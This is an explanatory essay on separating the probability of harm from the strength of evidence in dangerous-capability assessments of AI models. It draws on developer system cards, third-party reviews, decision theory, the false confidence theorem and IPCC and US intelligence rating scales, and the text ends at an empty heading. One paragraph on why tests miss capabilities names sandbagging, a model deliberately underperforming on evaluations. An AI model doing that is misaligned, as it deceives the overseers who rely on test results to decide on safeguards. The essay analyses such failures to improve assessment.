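# Evidential Confidence and Probability in Assessments of Dangerous AI Capabilities

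## What a dangerous capability assessment reports

A dangerous capability assessment is a study of whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Assessors give the model tasks and questions, and sometimes have people work alongside it. From the results, they judge how probable serious harm is and how strong the evidence for that judgement is. A short verdict such as "low risk" can leave a reader unsure whether the assessors tested the model thoroughly and found little danger or barely tested it at all. This raises the question of whether they should report the probability of harm and the strength of the evidence separately.

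*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes the goal of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. It recommends examining capabilities such as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, skill at AI research, and autonomy that would make a system harder to control.

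Developers run many of these assessments themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card (a document on a model's tests and safeguards) with each release and a broader risk report at intervals. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic did most of the testing in-house. Outside groups depend on access that the developer grants, and they often work in a hurry. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, the group received OpenAI's model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on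 a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all.

Developers use assessment results to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access, delay a release or investigate further (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a large jump in its capabilities, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

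### From a test score to a probability of harm

Getting from a test score to a statement about harm takes three inferences: from the score to a capability, from the capability to a threshold, and from the threshold to a probability of harm. Anthropic makes all three in its biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic ran three automated tests of whether the model could help with known biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which cover the planning needed to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. In the last test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. It met all five grading criteria for one pathogen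 out of ten, while Anthropic requires ten out of ten for even "low concern". Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model may cross a capability threshold it calls CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. It treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, applied the matching safeguards, and rated the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

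Inferring a model's capability from its score requires assuming that the model performed about as well as it can and that the test measures what it appears to measure. Either assumption can fail. Claude models tend to refuse dangerous biology requests, so Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. The automatic grader for the DNA test can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would yield no functioning virus, and Anthropic intends to retire the test. Human graders also disagree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. Song and colleagues consider it a general weakness of the field that existing tests often measure quirks of test-taking instead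 of real ability.

Developers define thresholds by what people could achieve with the model, but a test produces a score. To conclude from a score of 0.87 on a virology task that a model "significantly helps a novice", one must assume that the task represents the steps where novices fail and that a novice could get the same performance out of the model. Anthropic's testers gave some reason to doubt the second assumption. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while users who didn't know how carried the errors forward.

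The judgement is harder at the next threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had the specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results look like movement towards the threshold, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, because the model rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Someone who gave the exercise more weight could have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

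**Threshold to probability of harm.** A model may be able to help with a weapon and never do so, because nobody tries or because the safeguards hold. For a given period, a rough decomposition is:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(they get past the safeguards, if they try) × P(they succeed, with the model's help)

For illustration, suppose these probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%, which gives a product of 0.1%. If the safeguards fail completely, the product rises to 0.5%, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. Capability tests inform only the last factor, and only partly, because success also depends on materials, laboratory skill and luck. Severity has to be assessed separately. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability results alone cannot express risk, and they find little guidance on how to include such results in a wider risk model.

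A model can cross a warning threshold while the risk of catastrophic harm remains low. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research, in which models could take over or greatly speed up the work of human research teams. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

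### Probability and evidential confidence

Probability is how likely an event or claim is, from 0 to 100%. Evidential confidence, or confidence for short, is how strong the evidence behind a judgement is. It depends on the amount of evidence, its quality, its relevance to the claim, and its consistency.

Suppose two reports both give a 5% probability that a certain model would seriously help a novice make a weapon. The first team ran a large uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. It randomly assigned several hundred novices to the two groups, had them work for weeks on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and found that the group with the model did hardly better. The team gave 5% to allow for the chance that the study missed something. The second team gave the model three multiple-choice tests and guessed from its middling scores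 how much practical help it would be.

Both teams report 5%, but the first has much stronger evidence for its figure. If a small practical study then found that novices did well with the model, the second team might have to raise its estimate to 40%. The first team would want to know why the new study disagreed with its own, and would probably raise its estimate much less. The second team's obvious next step is to run a better test before anyone relies on its figure.

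Either level of probability can go with either strength of evidence:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low probability** | Three quizzes suggest that the model would be little use to a novice, and one good study could overturn that. | A large trial with novices found almost no benefit, and more testing would probably change little. |
| **High probability** | A few expert testers came away alarmed, but nobody has measured whether novices gain anything. | In several trials, novices with the model completed critical steps that novices without it could not. |

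The top left cell is the easiest to misread, because readers can mistake a low figure for the result of a search. A real example is Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) concluded in an earlier review that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for automated research.

Tests of an AI model can miss a dangerous capability for several reasons. Assessors may fail to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by allowing it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. This shortfall is called an elicitation gap. The model may also underperform on purpose, either of its own accord or because its developer made it do so, which is known as sandbagging. Finally, the tests may cover only some of the relevant routes to harm, conditions and users. In any of these cases, assessors may report a low probability based on tests that would have given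 low results even if the model had the capability.

### Why a confidence interval is something else

Many published scores come with a 95% confidence interval, and the name invites confusion. The interval deals with one narrow problem. A test is a sample of questions, and another sample of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual approximation for the interval is:

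*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A model that scores 60% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With 2,500 questions, the interval narrows to about 58% to 62%. The formula doesn't account for whether the questions are relevant to making a weapon, whether the model was trying, or whether a novice could use the answers. A developer could therefore make the interval as narrow as it liked by adding similar questions and still learn little more about the risk.

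The mismatch gets worse when a test is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer measures gains in ability. As *p* approaches 1, the term *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero and the interval narrows, so the score looks most precise when the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. For example, a model that scores 98% on 500 questions gets an interval of only about one point either way.

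An assessment can report both statistical intervals and the developer's confidence in its conclusions. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave 95% intervals for the DNA screening test, calculated by repeatedly resampling the recorded trials, and also wrote that it was not confident that score differences would carry over to real-world success. In the section on automated research, it gave the model 161.98 on an index of general capability, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. That interval does not measure Anthropic's confidence in its risk assessment, which the section reports separately. It repeats the company's August verdict that the risk was low, but that it was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs that AI might be speeding up its research.

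### How assessors word a finding

The most explicit wording is a numerical probability, either a single figure or a range. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits this and less precise forms. Ziosi and colleagues cite its examples, which include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, and a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Verbal probabilities are less explicit than numbers but more explicit than ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses them in its section headings, which describe claims about hidden misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

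A risk level, such as "low" or "very low", usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It can also reflect the state of the evidence. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Other assessors report what they could not rule out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. In such a precautionary classification, the developer acts as if the model has crossed the threshold because the evidence cannot show that it hasn't. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies did the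 same in 2025. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so an assessor could use it for a 2% chance or a 60% chance.

Finally, assessors can report a finding and, separately, how confident they are in it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, did not cross the CB-2 threshold, and added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the August report, as Axios quotes it, the company was "less confident in this assessment" of an unreleased system, Model 2, than it had been in earlier reports. Readers can learn from both remarks that confidence had fallen, but not how high it was before or after.

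## Theory: is confidence more than a probability?

In principle, a probability already reflects weak evidence, because an assessor who knows little should avoid extreme figures. A report may therefore not need a separate statement of confidence. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about this for a century, and much of their disagreement depends on what decision the reader will use the probability to make.

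### Weight and ambiguity

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of an argument. The two teams in the previous section both reported 5%, but the one with the large trial had far more weight behind its figure.

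Weight is a narrower idea than evidential confidence. If a second good trial contradicts the first, assessors have more evidence, so the weight has gone up, but they may well feel less confident. Keynes also warned that we can compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. The comparison is easy when one body of evidence contains the other and adds to it. It is much harder when one team has three automated tests and another has interviews with five virologists, yet anyone who rates confidence from "low" to "high" has to rank such cases.

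Forty years later, Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that reasonable people take this kind of difference into account when they choose. In his best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player names a colour and wins a prize for drawing a ball of that colour. Most people prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they bet on.

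The problem is sharper with a single urn, a version that EconPort, an online economics resource, offers as an experiment. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between $100 for red and $100 for black, people tend to choose red. Given a choice between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", they tend to choose "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices:

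- Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black).
- Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red).

This is a plain inconsistency under the axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. But Ellsberg considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it, though not one that maximises expected value under any probabilities.

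### The case for a single number

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. Most would say Ellsberg's players are making a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) set out the argument in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, which was prompted by the conflicting estimates President Obama heard before the raid on Osama bin Laden.

They begin by showing that even a shaky belief corresponds to a number. Suppose a person can choose between winning a prize if a certain foreign leader falls this year and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls in 100 is red. A person who prefers the urn must think the leader's fall is at most 30% likely. Changing the number of red balls until the person is indifferent between the two bets reveals their probability.

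Ranges reduce to numbers in a similar way. Imagine two urns, one with 40% red balls and one with 80%, and a player who cannot tell them apart and picks one. The chance of drawing red is

½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60.

If a decision maker hears that a claim is either 40% or 80% likely and has no reason to favour either figure, they should act as if it were 60% likely. Acting on 50% would give the lower figure extra weight, which contradicts the belief that both are equally plausible. If the higher figure is twice as credible, they should act on 67%. The width of the range makes no difference, so "50 to 70%" and "20 to 100%" both imply 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that a range always implies a point estimate, even if the analyst declines to state it.

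Friedman and Zeckhauser answer Ellsberg on the same grounds. Someone who pays extra to bet on red from the 50–50 urn must think red is less than 50% likely in the other urn. If the same person would also pay extra to bet on black, they must think black is less than 50% likely there too. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think caution belongs in how a decision maker values outcomes. An analyst who adjusts probabilities to be cautious will understate the chance of a success and overstate the chance of an attack, and readers will no longer know what the analyst believes.

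This argument is weakest where it moves from a range to its midpoint. Averaging requires weights, and a range alone doesn't supply them. The midpoint of "between one in a million and one in ten" is about 5% on an ordinary scale, but about 0.03% on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts equally. Friedman and Zeckhauser run into a related problem when they complain that "remote", if it means 0 to 10%, amounts to 5% and may grossly exaggerate the risk of a nuclear attack. Assessors are better placed than their readers to choose the weights, which is a good reason for them to state the number themselves.

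### When the strength of the evidence changes the decision

Friedman and Zeckhauser would keep statements of confidence, but they want analysts to use them to say how far a probability might move within a set period as new information arrives. They call this responsiveness. Philosophers often use the opposite term, resilience, for a probability that would move little.

In their illustration, analysts put a claim at 70%. If they have exhausted every source, they might be equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80% a month from now. If a decisive source is about to report, there might be a 35% chance of learning that the claim is true, a 15% chance of learning that it is false, and a 50% chance of no change. The analysts' probability today is 70% in both cases, but waiting is much more useful in the second. The possible future figures also average 70% in both cases, because analysts who expect their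 probability to rise should raise it now.

A small calculation shows when this matters. Assessors want to estimate the probability that a novice with a certain model will complete a critical laboratory step, and the developer's policy permits release only if that probability is below 8%. They describe their belief about the success rate with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and represents roughly the evidence from *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* successes in *n* new trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*).

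Beta(1, 19) represents about 20 trials' worth of evidence, and Beta(50, 950) represents about 1,000. Ten more novices try the step, and two succeed.

| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the new trials | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation before the new trials | 4.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Mean after 2 successes in 10 | 3/30 = 10% | 52/1,010 ≈ 5.1% |
| Decision under the 8% limit | changes from release to no release | stays at release |

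With the weaker evidence, two successes are enough to reverse the decision. With the stronger evidence, no result from ten trials could reverse it, since even ten successes would raise the mean only to 5.9%. (Ten out of ten would, of course, be a good reason to ask what had gone wrong in the earlier trials.)

To see what the new trials are worth, suppose that a release brings a benefit of 8 units, that one novice will try the step, and that a success would cost 100 units. If θ is the unknown success rate, the expected value of releasing the model is

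E[8 − 100θ] = 8 − 100 × E[θ].

Only the mean of θ appears in the formula, so releasing now is worth 3 units under either belief. A developer who has to choose today can ignore the spread, as Friedman and Zeckhauser maintain.

The choice between these distributions matters if the developer can test ten novices before deciding whether to release the model. Under Beta(1, 19), there is about an 11% chance that two or more will succeed, which would lead the developer to withhold the model. Withholding it in those cases raises the expected value from 3 units to about 3.37, so the test is worth running if running it, including the delay, loses less than 0.37 units. Under Beta(50, 950), the test has no value for this decision, because the developer would release the model whatever the result.

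The spread can also matter today if the reported mean isn't the probability of the event that the decision depends on. Suppose 100 novices will try the step and a single success would be a disaster. The probability of at least one success is about 84% under Beta(1, 19) and 99% under Beta(50, 950), because a success rate close to zero is more plausible on the weaker evidence. A Bayesian can easily accept this, since 84% and 99% are point estimates too, but a reader who had only the 5% mean could not calculate them.

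An estimate can be resilient without strong evidence behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts may have only low or medium confidence in an estimate and still expect it not to change, because nobody can gather better evidence in the time available. A narrow curve can also mislead, as a narrow confidence interval can, because a thousand irrelevant trials could produce the same Beta(50, 950) as a thousand relevant ones.

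### Ranges in place of a single number

Other critics of the Bayesian position don't require a single number. Theories of imprecise probability represent an assessor's belief as a set of probability distributions, and the assessor reports the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives for an event. For Ellsberg's single urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, while that of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A player who judges each bet by its worst case will choose red over black, because 1/3 is greater than 0. The same player will choose "black or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, over "red or yellow", which could be as low as 1/3. This pair of choices violates Savage's axioms, although both choices follow from the same rule.

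Using ranges makes decisions harder. With precise probabilities, a decision maker can use standard expected utility theory. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on climate reporting, observes that for ranges there are several competing rules and no orthodox one. If the range for a novice's success is 2% to 12% and the limit is 8%, a worst-case rule forbids release, while a rule that uses the midpoint, 7%, permits it. A strict worst-case rule would also forbid releasing almost any model that assessors had not yet studied closely.

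Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a way to clarify the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which use both a confidence rating and a probability scale called "likelihood". In their proposal, confidence attaches to a probability range, not to the event itself. Report authors start with the probability distributions they find most plausible and add less plausible ones in tiers, so the set for each confidence level contains the sets for all lower levels. For any event, they report the lowest and highest probabilities that the distributions in the set for a given level assign to it.

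Their toy example concerns how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The medium-confidence set contains two distributions, which put the probability of more than 6°C of warming between roughly 0 and 10%. The high-confidence set contains five distributions and would generally give a wider range, perhaps 0 to 33%. The two findings are compatible because there is good evidence that the probability is below 10% and stronger evidence that it is below 33%.

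An AI developer could report in the same form that the probability of serious help to novices is "below 3% with medium confidence and below 15% with high confidence". Under an 8% limit, the decision would depend on how much confidence the policy requires. In Hill's theory of choice, on which the proposal draws, higher-stakes decisions require more confidence, and therefore a wider probability range.

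*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticizes this proposal for letting authors raise their confidence without learning anything, simply by widening the range. Helgeson and his colleagues likened confidence to Keynes's weight, but if every distribution takes account of all the evidence, then every set of distributions rests on the same evidence and should have the same weight. The paper also argues that the proposal is hard to apply, because nobody has a principled method for sorting distributions into tiers, and for most climate variables authors lack distributions that reflect all the evidence. They could sort the distributions in published studies instead, but each of those usually reflects only part of the evidence, so the resulting range would not represent anyone's belief.

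The objection about weight correctly faults the comparison with Keynes, but it weakens the idea itself less. The same evidence can support a vague claim better than a precise one, so it is reasonable to be more confident in "below 33%" than in "below 10%". A confidence rating therefore means little without its range. A developer could get a "high confidence" rating by widening a range to "0 to 60%", and readers cannot compare the ratings in two reports whose ranges differ in width. The sorting problem is more serious. It is probably worse for AI than for the climate, because capability assessors seldom have even one full distribution to start from.

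### What a climate "likelihood" measures

All of this assumes that the probabilities in a report are degrees of belief or something close to them. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's "likelihoods" are not. He traced several of them back to the underlying studies and found that some were classical confidence levels and others were Bayesian probabilities. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the prior, the distribution the analyst started with.

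The IPCC sometimes merges confidence and probability. For the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a 90% interval of 0.89 to 1.17°C, and a classical study gave one of 0.92 to 1.30°C. The panel chose a range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, which covered the results of both studies and a third. It called this range "likely", which on its scale means a probability of at least 66%. In an earlier report, the panel explained a similar reduction from 90% as an allowance for remaining sources of uncertainty.

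In Dethier's view, a "likelihood" of this kind is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method the authors have, rather than a frequency or anybody's degree of belief. Such scores are useful for summarising a field in which researchers use many methods. But a decision maker who multiplies the score by how bad an outcome would be, as in the release example above, is treating it as a frequency or a degree of belief, and it may be neither. An AI report invites the same mistake if it puts a statistical interval from a benchmark next to an expert's guess without making clear which figures express what the assessors believe.

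Dethier also sketches a sensible rule for when to adjust each rating. Authors should change the likelihood if they are fairly sure which way a neglected factor would push the result, and lower their confidence if they don't know the direction. By this rule, assessors who suspect an elicitation gap should usually raise the stated probability of a dangerous capability, because such a gap makes tests understate what the model can do. Leaving the probability low and adding "low confidence" would wrongly imply that the error could go either way.

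### The false confidence theorem

Some statisticians have a deeper complaint, which is that a probability based on poor data can be systematically misleading. Their main example comes from satellite tracking. Operators estimate the positions of two satellites from noisy data and calculate the probability of a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examined how that probability behaves as the data get worse. Let *R* be the combined radius of the satellites and *S* the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, equal in both directions. The calculated probability is highest when the best estimate points to a direct hit, and even then it is only

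P(collision) = 1 − exp(−*R*²/(2*S*²)).

If *S* is ten times *R*, which is common, this comes to 0.5%, so the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. If the tracking errors are ten times larger still, the highest collision probability the operator can calculate falls to 0.005%, so worse data make the satellites look safer.

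A low threshold for alarm helps, but less so as *S* grows relative to *R*. A NASA team treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch about 91% of head-on collisions when *S* is ten times *R*, 65% when it is twenty times *R*, and none beyond about 34 times.

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. With poor data an analyst should hesitate to believe in a collision, but under this rule all the belief withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision". Their theorem covers most methods that express what we know about a continuous quantity as a probability distribution. Whatever the true value is, such a method will assign at least 99% belief to some false claim in at least 95% of possible datasets, and the same holds for any other percentages below 100%.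 The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution can give it hardly any probability. The claim that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it gets nearly all the belief.

Most statisticians have dismissed the result, as Martin acknowledged in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023). The proof helps explain why they dismissed it. A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compared the theorem to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Likewise, two satellites we know nothing about probably won't collide, because collisions are rare. The theorem also concerns performance at one fixed true value, so it doesn't contradict the fact that Bayesian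 probabilities are correct on average across cases if the prior matches how often the different values occur.

But the problem extends beyond tiny circles. Martin (2024) proved in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that it affects a broad class of claims about nonlinear quantities such as distances. In one of his examples, the standard method always gives a false claim a probability above 60%. Simple linear claims, such as "this quantity is above 3", are basically safe, but nobody has yet fully worked out which claims are affected. Balch and colleagues say that analysts must check, case by case, whether the affected claims are of practical interest.

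Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the satellite problem to vague priors combined with a nonlinear quantity. In their simulation of two satellites that would only just collide, the Bayesian method gave more confidence to a miss as the noise grew. Their classical alternative, built directly for the distance between the satellites, wrongly gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of the datasets. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, countered that the alternative is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". When the true distance was 2, it tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They prefer to give up additivity, so that poor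 data can lend little support to both "collision" and "no collision".

Vague priors and nonlinear quantities are common in risk estimates, although the theorem does not show that assessments of AI models suffer from false confidence or that adding a confidence rating would cure it. The rough formula for P(harm) in the previous section multiplied three probabilities. Assessors who know nothing about the steps on a route to harm might put each at 50%, which gives 12.5% for three steps. If they split the same route into ten steps and put each of those at 50%, the result is about 0.1%. The risk now looks negligible, even though they have learned nothing new about it. A careful Bayesian would give the smaller steps higher probabilities, but a reader who sees only "0.1%" cannot tell whether the assessors did so.

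### What follows for reports

Assessors should state a probability, because readers who have to act will otherwise infer one from less information than the assessors have. When a decision can wait for another test, assessors should also say which results would change the probability and by how much. "5%, but two successes among the next ten novices would take it to 10%" is more useful to a developer than "5%, low confidence", because it identifies a test worth running. If assessors use a confidence label, they should first correct the probability for any bias whose direction they know, then attach the label to a stated range.

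Theory cannot settle whether adding a confidence rating to a probability would help in practice. Readers might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". Developers might use the confidence rating to avoid blame. Some people suspect intelligence analysts of hedging their estimates for the same reason, a charge that Friedman and Zeckhauser mention but leave open. Dethier, a philosopher, expects the most useful guidance to come from studies of what decision makers want and need.

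## How climate and intelligence reports separate the two

Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts have worked for years under rules that distinguish probability from confidence. Each group tightened its rules after a public embarrassment, and neither has found them easy to follow.

### The IPCC's guidance

The IPCC's volunteer authors write reports for governments by reviewing published studies, not by doing new research. For the fourth report, in 2007, each of the panel's three working groups could choose among several ways of expressing uncertainty. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) recounts a well-known mistake in that report, which called it "very likely", meaning a probability above 90%, that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035. The intended date was about three centuries away.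 An outside review of the panel followed in 2010. The same year, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues) set out a common method for all three groups.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. The authors then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should increase with better evidence and more agreement, but there is no formula for choosing the level, so two teams could both rate a finding "medium evidence, high agreement" and choose different confidence levels.

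If authors can also quantify the uncertainty, using statistics, climate models or a survey of experts, they may state a probability on the "likelihood" scale. The table compares the scale's main terms with those in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

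| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC); almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC); roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC); almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's probability bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", while the bands in American intelligence reports meet only at their edges. A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report.

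The state of the evidence determines which ratings IPCC authors may use:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a confidence level or a probability.
- With only one of the two, they do the same if they can. Otherwise they report the evidence and agreement ratings as they stand, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they report only those two ratings.

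Further rules match the wording to what the authors know about a quantity. If they cannot tell whether it will rise or fall, they should give no confidence level. If they know the direction or rough size of the change, they should give a confidence level when possible. If they have a range, they should attach a probability to it when possible. They should state an event's probability, or a full probability distribution, only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level.

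Mastrandrea and colleagues expected IPCC authors to give either a confidence level or a probability for most findings, not both. A probability without a confidence level implies high confidence, but readers who haven't studied the IPCC guidance wouldn't know that.

Some findings do carry both ratings. The fifth report assessed how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and Herrando-Pérez and colleagues quote the result. The authors judged the warming "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence. They judged it "extremely unlikely" (at most 5%) to be below 1°C, also with high confidence, and "very unlikely" (at most 10%) to be above 6°C, with medium confidence. The confidence ratings tell the reader that the authors had a firmer basis for excluding very little warming than for excluding extreme warming. Anyone planning for the worst case needs to know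 that. The last rating also sits awkwardly with the guidance, since the authors gave a probability for an event while their confidence was only medium. (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's toy example in the previous section uses the same 6°C limit.)

### What authors did with the scales

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted every rating in the fifth report's volume on physical science, apart from its introductory chapter, and found 1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihoods. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were "low" to "medium", and 58% of the likelihoods were "likely" or "unlikely", the widest bands in common use. The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", were rare throughout.

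Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field with overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate. They blame the guidance, the complexity of the subject, and pressure from people who seize on any admission of doubt. But the counts alone can't show that the report writers were too cautious. Writers may state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts without a rating, so the counts leave out many of the findings they were surest of. The counts also give a minor detail about aerosols the same weight as a central conclusion. To find out whether "likely" was too cautious a rating, someone would have to check how often the "likely" findings turned out to be right.

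There is evidence that IPCC authors apply the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently. Some treat "very likely" and "very high confidence" as near equivalents, using the first for findings with numbers and the second for findings without. Others use the confidence level to judge the model or study that produced the probability. A single report may therefore use the terms in two different ways. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, adds that confidence levels often come from expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. The paper, whose co-authors include Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 guidance, recommends basing the levels on systematic reviews where these exist.

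Governments also have a hand in the wording, because their delegates approve each summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in an academic book about the IPCC, covers the 2021 meeting on the sixth report, for which the panel kept the 2010 guidance. Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence on human influence, and to "dominant" elsewhere because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. The chapter interprets these objections partly as a way to slow the meeting and raise doubts. German delegates pushed in the opposite direction. They asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain", and not simply a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean. (The authors answered that natural variation could mask the difference for a while.)

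A strict rating system can also encourage authors to leave out what they cannot rate. The fourth report did not assess how much rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets might add to sea levels, although it noted the omission. A sea wall designed from its main projections could have been too low. The 2010 guidance encourages authors to report improbable outcomes that would have severe consequences, using numbers if possible and words if not.

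### Intelligence estimates from 1976 to the bin Laden raid

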